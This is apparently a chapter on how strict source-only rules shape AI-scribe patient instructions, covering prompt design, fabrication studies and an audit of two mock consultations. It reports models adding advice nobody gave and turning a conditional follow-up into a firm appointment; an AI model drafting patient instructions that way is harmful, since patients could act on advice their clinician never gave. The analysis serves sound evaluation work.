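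Strictness also makes checking easier. A reviewer can settle a dispute about a quotation by searching the transcript, and a dispute about a paraphrase by comparing two sentences. A dispute about an inference needs clinical judgment, and two competent reviewers may never agree. Even deciding whether a transcript supports a claim can be difficult. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, asked five language models whether transcripts supported 862 claims from therapists' notes. All five agreed on only 381 (44%). One of the five was a small model, so a stronger panel might agree more often.

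Augnito's argument about paraphrase also applies to patient instructions, where it matters even more than in notes. A sheet that can only quote the visit would have to call the man's new medicine a "proton pump inhibitor". The rule that brand and generic names are interchangeable needs more care. The same man takes Zestril for his blood pressure, and the sample note correctly calls it lisinopril, but a patient with a box of Zestril at home might think lisinopril is a second medicine.

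The part about inference mostly does not apply to patient instructions. Many of the inferences that the paper defends are diagnoses or summaries of an examination, and instructions rarely need those unless the doctor shared them with the patient. Patients do need the plan, and the paper's standard is loosest there, because it accepts items that fit clinical guidelines even if nobody said them. Under that standard, a draft for the woman with the strained knee could tell her to use ice and avoid stairs. It could also include some of the specialist follow-up that GPT-4 invented in the study by Williams and colleagues, as long as a guideline recommended it. Models tend to add standard items like these, so an inference standard would allow many of the additions that the rule was meant to stop.

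A clinician who reads the instructions before the patient does can miss an inferred line as easily as the invented advice about ice, so review alone does not justify allowing inference. Clinicians at NYU Langone read the instructions first. Paul Testa, the chief health informatics officer there, told Becker's Hospital Review that "nothing we produce goes directly to the patient".

In AMA's *How electronic health record AI is changing medical summaries for doctors*, a physician describes a product that drafts the patient's summary from the note. With such a product, even a word-for-word quotation from the note can carry over an inference such as the ulcer, so the standard has to require checking the instructions against the visit itself.

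Paraphrase is the better default for patient instructions. Quotation alone produces text that patients may not understand, and inference allows advice that their clinician never gave. A clinician can still add an inference, but the software should not count it as said in the visit.

### What a strict standard leaves out

The price of this choice is that the instructions can be no more complete than the conversation. Doctors leave a lot unsaid.

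Missing warnings are the most worrying gap. In *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026) analysed 96 recorded calls between patients and general practitioners in south-west England. The doctors gave warnings, known as safety-netting advice, in 60.4% of the calls. But many calls covered several problems, and they gave this advice for only 43.4% of the problems. The rate fell from 51% for problems dealt with first to 22% for those dealt with third or later. Rates were similar in an older study of face-to-face visits.

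The researchers did not judge whether each problem needed a warning, and some problems surely didn't. But strict instructions drafted from these calls would contain no warning for more than half of the problems. Patients may not notice a missing warning. After 35 calls that included no such advice, 13 patients reported that they had received it.

When doctors did give a warning, it was often too vague to follow. Of the warnings, 35.5% were purely generic, such as advice to come back if things get worse, and 64.5% gave no timescale. If the doctor said only "Contact us if you have any problems," a faithful draft has to be just as vague, even though that doesn't help a patient decide whether tonight's fever can wait until Monday.

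Clear spoken advice can be awkward on paper too. *Factors affecting the documentation of spoken safety-netting advice in routine GP consultations* describes a doctor who wanted the patient to come back if they coughed up "horrid coloured stuff, greeny-browny". The instructions can say "green or brown phlegm" under the paraphrase standard, but must use the doctor's exact words under quotation only.

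Transcripts can also lack prescription details, because doctors often enter them on the computer without reading them out. *Post-Visit Patient Understanding About Newly Prescribed Medications* (Ho, Campos and Tarn, 2021) studied recordings of visits in which 81 patients received 111 new medicines.

| Detail | Share of new medicines for which the doctor mentioned it |
|---|---|
| How often to take it | 59% |
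| Side effects | 44% |
| Number of pills | 40% |
| How long to take it | 40% |
| Dose | 18% |

The recordings date from 2009 and 2010, and some of the doctors had attended a session that encouraged them to discuss these details. Other doctors may well have said less. A transcript-only draft would have omitted the dose of about four in five medicines.

Missing directions did little harm here, since patients got each direction right for more than 70% of the medicines. Ho and colleagues suspect they read the directions off the prescription. But patients said that 34 of the 62 medicines whose side effects the doctor never mentioned had no side effects. If patients interpret gaps in the written instructions the same way, an omission could mislead them as much as a false statement would.

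Some visits leave even more unsaid. In the 45 rehabilitation sessions that Hossain and colleagues studied, 475 of the 862 claims in the therapists' notes had no support in the transcript, according to a majority of the five models. Therapists watch how patients walk and how much help they need to stand, but usually don't describe it aloud. Drafts from simulated general medical visits recovered 77% to 83% of the claims in the clinicians' notes, compared with 17% to 43% for the rehabilitation sessions. The amount of information a strict rule would leave out therefore depends heavily on the clinic's specialty.

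### General advice with a label

A clinic can fill these gaps by writing standard advice in advance, which the model then copies unchanged into the instructions. The advice goes under its own heading, such as "General advice for knee strains", so patients can see that it did not come from their conversation.

Emergency department discharge instructions are often a mixture of standardised templates and passages that clinicians write for the individual, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Instructions drafted with scribes tend not to label which text is which. In a vendor's help page, *Safety‑Netting and Follow‑Up Blocks That Save Time*, Power advises clinicians to paste standard wording into their template so that it is "never missed". One block recommends "ice 10–15 minutes, 3–4 times daily". If a model had added that line to the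 knee instructions unprompted, it would be a fabrication. Here a clinician has chosen it, but the patient would see the same line either way.

Smith's *patient handout*, a template shared by a user on Heidi's website, opens with a sentence explaining that the handout contains both information from the consultation and general advice. The sample text then mixes the two. It describes the discussion of exercise as part of the visit, but does not show whether the emergency advice about chest pain and severe headache came from the visit or was added as general advice.

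Standard text can also contradict the doctor. Power's sample warning tells patients to seek help if a fever lasts more than 48 hours, but the doctor in the knee visit wanted a call the same day. Pasting the block into those instructions would weaken their most important warning. Power tells clinicians to edit the specifics afterwards, but that only works if someone notices the conflict. A safer design would place the doctor's warnings first and add a standard block only for topics the visit did not cover.

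Putting general advice in a separate document keeps it from mixing with personal advice. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the medical reference UpToDate, offers more than 7,500 patient leaflets inside Epic's software. Abridge (2024) announced that its draft notes would link to UpToDate's recommendations, which keeps general guidance out of the notes themselves, but the links are for clinicians, not patients. None of these examples includes evidence that patients notice the difference between general and personal advice, so a clinic that relies on a label should ask a few patients what they think it means.

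### Items from the signed orders

For prescriptions, tests and referrals, the signed order is often a better source than the transcript. It contains the dose and frequency that the doctor never said aloud, and the doctor has already taken responsibility for it. A support standard can require each line of the instructions to match either the transcript or a signed order.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Discharge Instructions for Diabetic Kidney Disease*, tested a similar approach at a hospital in China. They gave a DeepSeek model the diagnoses, test results and discharge orders of 101 patients, plus optional keywords from clinicians, and told it not to invent conditions or treatments. Junior doctors then reviewed and revised the drafts. Four senior specialists rated the revised drafts above instructions that other junior doctors had written unaided, including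 on accuracy and safety. For 100 of the 101 patients, the revised draft's overall score was at least one point higher out of five.

A gap that large warrants caution. The specialists could tell from the layout which documents involved AI, and the comparison texts came from routine work on busy wards. The prompt also called for targeted recommendations whenever a test result was abnormal, so the drafts were not limited to the orders. The study shows that drafting from orders is practical, but it does not show how many unsupported items this prevents.

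Some of the software needed for this is already on sale. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes a feature that queues orders from the conversation, and Abridge also captures orders for the clinician to review. Because these tools work from speech, a queued order can contain the same mishearing as the note. The instructions should therefore use only signed orders, so the software has to wait for the signature or update the draft afterwards. Orders are also a poor source for conditions. If the doctor orders an X-ray now, to be done only if the knee has not settled in two weeks, that condition may appear only in the transcript.

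### Gaps shown to the clinician

Some gaps can't be filled from approved text or an order. The woman with the sore knee can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so no order will include a dose. The software can leave the dose blank and ask the clinician, "Ibuprofen: no dose mentioned. Add one?"

Edwards and colleagues suggest AI tools that detect missing safety-netting during the consultation and prompt the doctor to give it. The advantage over adding the warning afterwards is that the patient hears it and can ask about it, and the instructions can then include it under even the strictest standard. They did not test the idea, and doctors may tire of prompts about problems that need no warning.

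Software can mark missing details, as the scribe that Menz and colleagues tested did. Hossain and colleagues' system instead fills the gaps itself. It lists topics from the transcript that a draft has left out, then prompts a model to add them. This recovered missing content, but a checking model found support in the transcript for only 75% of the 4,703 claims that three models added. The checker may have wrongly rejected some of the rest. Even so, it would be safer to show the list to a clinician, who can quickly tell which topics the patient needs to read about.

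## Writing the verbatim-only rule into the prompt

Once a clinic has settled on a support standard, a developer has to write it into a prompt that a model will follow. Vendors rarely publish these prompts. In July 2025, however, Morse and colleagues published the ones behind Included Health's scribe, omitting only the sample outputs. The prompt for the plan contains a strict verbatim-only rule, but the prompt for the patient instructions does not.

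### The system at Included Health

Included Health built the scribe into its own health record software in November 2024. Within three months, clinicians were using it for nearly 70% of virtual primary care visits and 40% of urgent care visits. More than 540 clinicians have used it at least once. Whisper transcribes the recording, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drafts the documents from the transcript.

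In a test on 32 mock visits, Whisper had a word error rate of 26% against human transcripts, or 21% after the developers supplied a list of 200 medical terms. Many of these errors were presumably trivial, but a rule that makes the draft follow the transcript word for word also makes it repeat the transcript's mistakes.

GPT-4o writes three parts of the note in parallel: the history of the present illness, recent medical encounters with vital signs, and the assessment with the plan. Each part then goes back to GPT-4o with a verification prompt, for six calls in total. A separate prompt produces the patient instructions, also directly from the transcript. The six calls cover only the note, so the instructions apparently aren't verified. The instructions don't draw on the finished plan either, so a strict rule in the plan prompt doesn't keep invented items out of them.

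### The plan prompt, clause by clause

The plan prompt first has the model check whether the clinician and patient discussed a treatment plan. The model should summarise the action items only if they did. An instruction that only said "write the plan" would imply that one existed.

The prompt then tells the model to note, "if present", further tests, referrals, medications or procedures, and follow-up, and to give the exact dose of a prescribed medicine "if available". Without these conditions, the list of headings could work like the required fields in Usman's forms, which led to invented answers. The conditions, and a further sentence telling the model to leave out whatever is missing, allow it to skip a heading.

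If the visit produced no plan, the model should return only the sentence "Patient was not provided a plan". This gives it something legitimate to write when there is nothing to report. Software can easily detect a fixed sentence, and a clinician who did give a plan will see at once that something went wrong. But the sentence only covers visits with no plan at all. The response format at the end of the prompt lists each diagnosis with its plan underneath, "for all diagnoses". If the doctor discussed two problems and made a plan for only one, the model may still invent an item to fill the space under the other.

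The central rule allows only plan items that are "explicitly and verbatim stated in the transcript". "Explicitly" excludes advice that merely follows from the conversation, such as a warning about naproxen after the doctor has stopped ibuprofen. "Verbatim", taken literally, also excludes paraphrase. The next sentence adds that the model must not "infer, guess, fabricate or generate" anything the transcript does not directly contain. The first three verbs cover drawing a conclusion, supplying a missing dose and making up an item, but "generate" is odd because a language model generates everything it writes.

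Some errors pass this rule because they use words from the transcript. The doctor in the audit by Fox and colleagues did say "thumb spica" before withdrawing it, and the patient in the Amsterdam cardiology clinic did talk about chemotherapy. A draft that turns "we might think about an X-ray" into an X-ray appointment also passes. The rule doesn't cover who spoke, whether the doctor later changed course, or whether an item depended on a condition, so a developer who wants to prevent these errors has to name them separately.

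### Instructions that conflict with the rule

The same prompt tells the model to summarise the plan and to include only verbatim items. The model cannot fully do both, because summarising means shortening and rewording. Other requirements for the note make quoting harder. The model must write as the clinician and replace "he" or "she" with "the patient" or "they". It must also always write in English, so it cannot quote a visit held in Spanish.

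The prompts also require the model to check the spelling of medicines, and give three weight-loss drugs as examples (Wegovy, Zepbound and Mounjaro). Correcting a misheard drug name is sensible, but it departs from the transcript. Naming the same three drugs in every prompt could also make the model more likely to choose one of them when a word is garbled.

The plans in the company's published sample notes are paraphrases, so GPT-4o evidently treated "verbatim" as "stay close to what people said". The developers may have wanted that, but when a model cannot follow an instruction literally, how far it relaxes the instruction may vary from one visit to the next. A clinic that has chosen the paraphrase standard should state it in the prompt and include borderline examples.

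The prompt for the history calls for an "extremely detailed and thorough" text that should generally exceed 200 words, although the shared preamble calls for concise writing. A short visit for a repeat prescription may not contain 200 words of history. The prompt also includes the instruction "Don't mention any gaps in information or express uncertainty". The developers probably wanted to avoid clutter, but a reader then can't see what is missing. If a patient thinks the pain "maybe" began on Tuesday, the model may drop the "maybe" and present Tuesday as certain.

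The verification prompt would catch few of these problems. It tells the model to edit as little as possible, remove statements that a topic "was not mentioned", and check the note's list of denied symptoms against the transcript. It doesn't check for added tests, doses or follow-up. The model might even delete "Patient was not provided a plan", since that sentence also reports that something is absent.

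A more targeted check can help. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) tested prompts that extract when a symptom began. Adding a self-verification step to the worked examples raised the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed answers, from 0.86 to 0.94. That test covered a single field in written records, which leaves a model much less room to add things than a page of advice does.

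### The prompt for patient instructions

Unlike the plan prompt, which has too many rules to obey at once, the patient-instructions prompt has too few. It lacks both the general requirements against adding content and the preamble, which includes the line "Strictly adhere to the information provided in the transcript". GPT-4o is told to use the transcript, summarise the key topics and follow-up items, and write in a conversational, professional voice with simple language and section titles. The instruction to summarise follow-up items no longer has the qualifier "if present", and the prompt has no fixed sentence for visits without them.

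Morse and colleagues praise the resulting instructions for "educating and reminding patients". Educating patients, unlike reminding them, usually requires explanation from outside the transcript, as the human-written summaries in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* suggest.

The prompt also tells GPT-4o to follow the style and format of sample instructions. The general requirements in the note prompts include a warning not to copy content from the examples. The patient-instructions prompt lacks this warning, so nothing in it guards against copying a follow-up line from a sample.

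In 2024, Hegselmann and colleagues cleaned the five examples given to GPT-4, and unsupported items fell from 14 to 8, or from 0.70 to 0.40 per summary. They called the difference "only marginal". Their annotators accepted general medical advice, such as taking medications as prescribed, so a verbatim standard would have produced higher counts. The result is weak evidence about today's models, but checking a handful of examples against their transcripts takes little effort.

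### What Included Health measured

The company had language models compare AI-written histories from 32 mock visits with notes written by experts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the AI history in 97% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 84%. Morse and colleagues write that the judge received the two notes and a scoring guide, and they don't mention giving it the transcript. The guide gives points for a clear timeline and a thorough account of symptoms. A judge without the transcript can't distinguish a fabricated symptom from a real one, so it may give points for the fabricated one.

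The developers also compared drafted histories with the versions that clinicians submitted. The drafts were 4% longer on average and very similar in meaning. This comparison shows what clinicians changed, but an error they overlooked would count as agreement. In a survey, 94% of the clinicians who responded reported less mental effort during visits, and 97% reported a lighter documentation burden.

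None of these tests measured fabrication in the patient instructions. Included Health coaches clinicians to review the instructions for hallucinations, but it does not keep visit transcripts, so nobody can check the instructions from past visits against them.

### Looser wording in the CREOLA study

The scribe company TORTUS used a rule that is easier to follow. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025) describes the company's tests on CREOLA, its platform for labelling errors in AI-drafted notes. All six prompts printed in the paper restrict the note to what the transcript mentions, with adverbs such as "specifically", "explicitly" or "strictly". A model can obey this rule while summarising in its own words. However, the doctor in the knee visit did mention an X-ray, so this wording is no better at preventing hardening.

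TORTUS tells the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where the transcript has no information, while Included Health's verification prompt removes statements the transcript doesn't support. A visible gap is safer in a draft that a clinician will review.

Asgari and colleagues used 25 mock primary care consultations from PriMock57, the public collection that Included Health also used. In 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, they produced 450 notes with a 2023 version of GPT-4. They recruited 50 doctors to review the notes, with two checking each sentence and a senior clinician settling disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

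The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), or about two sentences for every five notes. They judged that the notes had omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Major errors made up 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions, and major hallucinations were most common in the plan. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research. Studies differ in what they count, so a vendor's percentage is hard to interpret without knowing its unit.

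Changing the prompt or workflow made a considerable difference:

| Setup, 25 notes each | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: an early structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Experiment 8: new template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 5: model first breaks the transcript into facts | 25 | 47 | 188 |

TORTUS advertises a 75% reduction in major hallucinations, which matches the drop from four to one between experiments 3 and 8. Three fewer errors in 25 notes could easily be luck, though the fall in omissions is more convincing. Both prompts had the rule against adding content, so it cannot explain the improvement. The template, the style rules and the option to mark a problem's status as "unknown" all changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

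One weakness of the better prompt is that it always requires the model to document whether the patient has drug allergies, which is risky if nobody asked. Another prompt in the series instructed the model to write "No known allergies" when the transcript mentioned none. A developer who checks a prompt for source-only wording should also look for instructions like this one, which require the model to break the source-only rule.

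### Quotations first, rewriting second

A stronger design uses two model calls. The first selects the transcript passages that contain advice, plans or warnings, and the second rewrites them in plain language. The first call can follow a strict quotation rule and the second can follow a paraphrase rule, so neither has to follow both. A reviewer can also check each finished line against one short passage.

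*ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which concerns question answering over research papers, includes prompts that could serve as a pattern for the first step. The model may extract only text that explicitly addresses the question, must leave the wording unchanged and must return an empty list if nothing is relevant. In a second version, the model must also include surrounding sentences that a reader needs for context. In a medical visit, those sentences often contain a condition or a correction.

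Experiment 5 in the CREOLA study shows how this design can go wrong. GPT-4 first restated the transcript as a list of short facts, then wrote the note from that list alone, so it could not recover a "not" or "if" that the list had left out. Major hallucinations rose from 4 in experiment 3 to 25, and omissions rose too. Restating the transcript instead of quoting it probably made losing such words more likely, although the experiment didn't test quotation.

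*AegisVox* (2026) describes a prompt that avoids both weaknesses. GPT-5.4 writes a clinical note from a fixed list of facts, but it also receives the whole transcript and may use only the facts that the transcript supports. It must preserve negation, uncertainty, timing, speaker roles and "the final state after corrections". That last requirement addresses the withdrawn thumb splint, and developers could add it to almost any scribe prompt.

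### A reference for each item

The *AegisVox* prompt also requires every item in the note to cite at least one fact from the list and to include the source quotation for the first fact cited. Patients don't need to see these references, but the reviewing clinician or software can use them to check each item. Software can also automatically hold back any item without a reference.

A genuine quotation does not guarantee that the whole item has support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions along with relevant sections of medical guidelines. The models had to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Software checked that the quotation was real, apart from small differences in formatting, and an LLM judge decided whether it supported the entire claim. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample.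 The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported after a search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

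The larger models copy accurately, but their quotations often support only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy and attached a quotation that supported the aspirin but not the 12 weeks. Much of the missing support was elsewhere in the text the model had read. If an AI scribe did the same, its advice would often be sound, but the quotation wouldn't prove it and the clinician would still have to search the transcript.

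Some claims were also stronger than their source, for example saying "must" where the guideline had "should". This hardening was the main fault in 1.7% to 7.7% of the claims with a genuine quotation, depending on the model. Checking only that the quotation is real would not catch it.

When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require support for every point in a claim, most models improved, though a gap remained. Keeping items short would also help, because a line with one instruction needs one quotation, while a line that combines a drug, dose, duration and reason may need four.

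Software can also work out the references itself. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) does this using the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the source as it writes. In one example, a model summarising a consultation about a skin condition invented a link to polycystic ovary syndrome. The sentence with the invented link had the weakest connection to the source, scoring 0.016, while partly supported sentences scored 0.020 and 0.023 and a well-supported one scored 0.027. Because these scores are close, a developer would have to choose the cut-off carefully.

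### Quotations copied by code

A model doesn't need to copy text exactly if ordinary software can do it. The software numbers the lines of the source, the model returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, and the software fetches the text. The model can still pick the wrong line, but it can't alter or invent text.

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, tested this on hospital guidelines in London. Three clinicians rated an open model's answers to 96 questions. They compared line selection with a prompt that told the model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences:

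| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The word "smallest" probably caused most of the difference in omissions. A prompt that asks for the minimum can lead the model to omit a warning, which is a real danger in patient instructions. The additions under line selection were real guideline text that the answer didn't need.

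Ive and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to copy the relevant sentences. With the same model, line selection recovered 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% for plain copying, but produced answers more than twice as long. Plain copying did better on measures that also penalise extra text. A clinic most concerned about omitted warnings would still have reason to prefer line selection, since a clinician can delete an unnecessary line more easily than notice a missing one.

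Another approach lets the model do the copying but restricts which words it can produce. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) proposes this for passages that must match the source exactly. The approach requires control over how the model generates text, which a clinic that rents a model through an online service may not have.

Guidelines consist of finished sentences, whereas people in a medical visit interrupt each other and trail off. Copied lines from a transcript would make poor patient instructions, so they work better as evidence beside the rewritten text. For the invented knee visit, the result might look like this:

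| Transcript line | Doctor's words, fetched by software | Line for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | "Take ibuprofen with food for a week." | "Take ibuprofen with food for one week." [Dose: doctor to complete] |
| 55 | "If it hasn't settled in two weeks, we might think about an X-ray." | "If your knee has not settled in two weeks, we may consider an X-ray." |
| 57 | "Call the same day if it goes hot and swollen or you get a fever." | "Call us the same day if your knee becomes hot and swollen, or if you have a fever." |

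Advice about ice would have no line number, so the software could block it. The rewriting step can still introduce errors, such as dropping the "may" in the second row, but the doctor's words appear beside the rewritten text.

### Blank fields

The missing ibuprofen dose needs a field that the model may leave empty, because a template that expects an answer can draw one out.

*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in simulated ward rounds. The researchers gave the models a detailed template with a section for most organ systems, so that fewer details would be left out. The models then sometimes wrote plans for hormone or blood problems that nobody had discussed. One note stated that the patient needed no transfusion at present, although the team had never talked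 about transfusion.

The study also compared two Claude models on five cases with the same prompt. The newer model omitted fewer clinical details than the older one (9.3% versus 21.6%) but made more unsupported additions (3.9% versus 1.3%). Only the difference in omissions was statistically significant. The newer model's notes were about twice as long, and the longer notes among its five contained more additions. Five notes are very few, but the pattern is another reason to avoid a minimum word count like the one in Included Health's history prompt.

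A prompt should therefore let the model leave any field empty and tell it how to mark the gap. Permission alone may not be enough with a weaker model, as Usman's test showed. Software can remove empty headings before the patient sees the document and show the gaps to the clinician.

The system in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) asks the clinician about gaps in the draft note. Its prompt tells the model to write the one question that would most improve the note, without naming any drug, test or value that is not already in the transcript or draft. Without that restriction, a question such as "Was that 400 mg?" could suggest an answer. The model can also decline to ask anything if the draft is already adequate, which should reduce the number of unnecessary questions doctors have to dismiss.

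### How well current models obey

The wording of a restriction seems to affect how well models follow it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) compares ways of telling a model to disregard everything after a certain date. Models consistently used less knowledge from after the date when given an explicit limit, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", than when given a hint, such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Included Health's note prompts have an explicit limit, but its patient-instructions prompt merely tells the model to use the transcript, which is closer to a hint.

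Even when a prompt explicitly limits what a model may use, other knowledge may still influence its output. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models told to ignore what they knew could avoid mentioning later events, but their forecasts still benefited from that knowledge. Keeping information out of the text is more useful in patient instructions than in forecasting, because an item that is left out can't mislead anyone. But a model's habits could still influence how it completes a garbled sentence or which of two conflicting remarks it treats as the plan.

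The direct evidence on medical drafting is older or comes from small tests. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 added follow-up appointments despite being told to include only what was in the source. Zhang and colleagues report more recent results, but they chose questions that the guidelines could answer and expect that models might do worse when the evidence is missing, as when a doctor mentions no warning signs.

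No published controlled test appears to have measured how a verbatim-only rule affects patient instructions drafted from visit transcripts. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* examines a similar question, whether constrained drafting keeps summaries for patients faithful to their source, but it starts from physiological records instead of a conversation. It is therefore unknown how many unsupported items the rule removes, or how much useful content it removes with them.

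A developer could compare these rules using the public PriMock57 consultations. The same model would draft instructions from each transcript under four prompts that differ only in the rule: no rule, a "mentioned in the transcript" rule, a paraphrase rule and a verbatim-only rule. Reviewers who didn't know which prompt produced which draft would then count unsupported items, hardening and omissions. Omissions need to be counted because otherwise a prompt that produced an almost empty page would score best.

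## A worked check of two mock consultations

Morse and colleagues published complete sample outputs for two mock consultations. Each sample includes a plan that GPT-4o drafted under the verbatim-only rule and patient instructions that it drafted without the rule. The recordings and transcripts of both consultations are public, so anyone can compare the drafts with what the doctor said.

The line-by-line check below was done for this reference and was not reported by Morse and colleagues. It covers advice, meaning anything the patient should do, take or watch for. Each item is judged by the paraphrase standard.

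### The PriMock57 consultations

Both visits come from *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 57 mock primary care consultations that seven clinicians from Babylon, a British telehealth company, recorded over five days. Company employees played the patients, according to the project's repository. Each patient studied a case card with symptoms, history and medications, then spoke to a clinician over telemedicine software for about nine minutes. The cards covered only the patient's side, so the clinicians improvised their advice. The clinicians also wrote SOAP notes. Because the collection contains no real patient's data, Babylon could release the audio, human transcripts and notes.

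The quotations below come from a copy of the human transcripts on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Included Health's scribe worked from Whisper's transcripts, which the company has not published, so some differences between speech and draft may be speech recognition errors. These can be large. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues show that Google's machine transcript of the eczema visit turned the allergy medicine fexofenadine into "fix the penalty in". A speech recognition error could explain a wrong drug name or number, but is unlikely to explain a whole paragraph about food.

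The samples are the first two consultations in the collection, which makes it less likely that Included Health searched for its best results, but two visits are too few to estimate an error rate. The drafts also come from a system described in 2025 and built on a 2024 model, so a current product might do better or fail differently.

### Gastroenteritis

In the first consultation, a man has had diarrhoea and cramps for three days and vomited at the start. The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, possibly from a Chinese takeaway.

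| Advice in the patient instructions | What the doctor said | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Drink plenty of fluids | Keep "well hydrated" | Supported |
| At least eight glasses a day | No amount | Not said |
| Consider a rehydration solution such as Dioralyte | Dioralyte, from the pharmacy | Supported |
| Paracetamol if weak or feverish, two tablets up to four times a day | The same, "for the first few days" | Supported, but the time limit is missing |
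| Avoid solid foods until symptoms improve | No advice about food | Not said |
| Reintroduce bland foods like rice, bananas or toast | No advice about food | Not said |
| Take two to three days off work | The same | Supported |
| Avoid activities that may exhaust you | Only to "rest" | Not said |
| Arrange a visit if no better in three to four days | The same | Supported |
| Arrange a visit if symptoms get worse | Nothing about getting worse | Not said |
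| Possible stool test at that visit | "We may need to do further tests" | Supported |
| Seek help promptly for blood in stool or vomit, or severe pain | No such warning | Not said |

By this count, 6 of the 12 items have no support in the visit. A reviewer who treated the food advice as one item, and the lines about worsening, blood and pain as another, would count 4 of 10. If that reviewer also accepted "avoid activities that may exhaust you" as a paraphrase of "rest", the count would fall to 3 of 10. A reviewer who kept the original 12 items but listed blood in the stool, blood in the vomit and severe pain separately would count 8 of 14. The share of unsupported items therefore ranges from 30% to 57% for the same page.

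The number of unsupported items also depends on the standard of support. Under the looser inference standard in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, a reviewer might accept the warnings and the activity advice, which would leave three of the original 12 items unsupported.

A reviewer who searched the transcript for "blood" would find several matches, but these are the doctor's questions about blood in the man's stool and vomit, not advice about when to seek help. The food advice may have a similar origin. The man said he had been managing "liquid foods mainly", and GPT-4o may have turned this into an instruction. It could equally have added standard advice for a stomach bug, and the output alone doesn't show which happened.

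Some supported lines also changed in the draft. It replaced the doctor's time limit on paracetamol with "as needed for relief". For standard 500 mg tablets, two tablets four times a day is the usual adult maximum, so the missing limit matters more than it would for a smaller dose. The doctor told the man that he "may have" gastroenteritis, but the draft turned this into a diagnosis that "we" had made, which slightly overstates the doctor's certainty. The draft also left out the doctor's view that the man didn't need antibiotics.

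One change improved on the doctor's wording. The doctor said Dioralyte helps replenish "minerals and vitamins", and the draft has "minerals and electrolytes", which better describes a rehydration solution. A strict quotation rule would have kept the doctor's mistake.

### Eczema

The second patient, a 31-year-old man with a history of eczema, has an itchy rash on his chest, hands and inner elbows. A steroid cream from the pharmacy has not helped. The doctor suspects a flare-up and offers stronger treatment.

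| Advice in the patient instructions | What the doctor said | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use a stronger steroid cream for seven to ten days | A stronger steroid, used regularly for "the next week to ten days" | Supported |
| Use emollients in the bath and shower for seven to ten days | The same | Supported |
| Try fexofenadine | "Definitely worth trying" | Supported |
| Keep a diary of possible triggers | The same | Supported |
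| Review the diary at the next appointment | Discuss triggers if they turn out to be the cause | Hardened |
| Schedule a follow-up consultation in one week | "Come back and see me next week if things don't get better" | Hardened |
| Get in touch sooner if symptoms do not improve | Return next week in that case | Timing changed |
| Get in touch sooner about any new issues | Nothing about new issues | Not said |

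The follow-up line is the clearest error. The doctor wanted to see the man again only if the treatment failed, but the draft made the appointment unconditional. It then attached the condition to a different instruction, making a lack of improvement a reason to call before the week was up. The doctor had wanted him to use the emollients for seven to ten days before deciding whether they worked. A patient who followed the draft might call on day three, before finishing an ordinary course of treatment.

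The draft also contains an ambiguous phrase that the table doesn't capture: "a stronger steroid cream and emollients to use in the bath and shower". The doctor meant that only the emollients (moisturisers) were for the bath and shower, but a patient could reasonably think the steroid cream was too.

### The rule-bound plans and the clinicians' notes

The published samples also let readers compare the patient instructions, the plan drafted under the verbatim-only rule, and the note the clinician wrote.

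| Topic | Said in the visit | Plan, with the rule | Instructions, without the rule | Clinician's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis: food | No advice | No advice | Avoid solids, then eat bland foods | No advice |
| Gastroenteritis: no better | Return in 3–4 days | Return in 3–4 days | Return in 3–4 days | Review in 3–5 days |
| Gastroenteritis: worse | No advice | No advice | Arrange another visit | See earlier |
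| Eczema: steroid | A stronger one, for 7–10 days | A stronger cream | A stronger cream, for 7–10 days | Betnovate, twice daily |
| Eczema: emollient | In bath and shower, for 7–10 days | In bath and shower | In bath and shower, for 7–10 days | Cetraben, up to four times a day |
| Eczema: antihistamine | Loratadine or Piriton, then an offer of fexofenadine | Loratadine or Piriton, plus fexofenadine | Fexofenadine | A trial, no product named |
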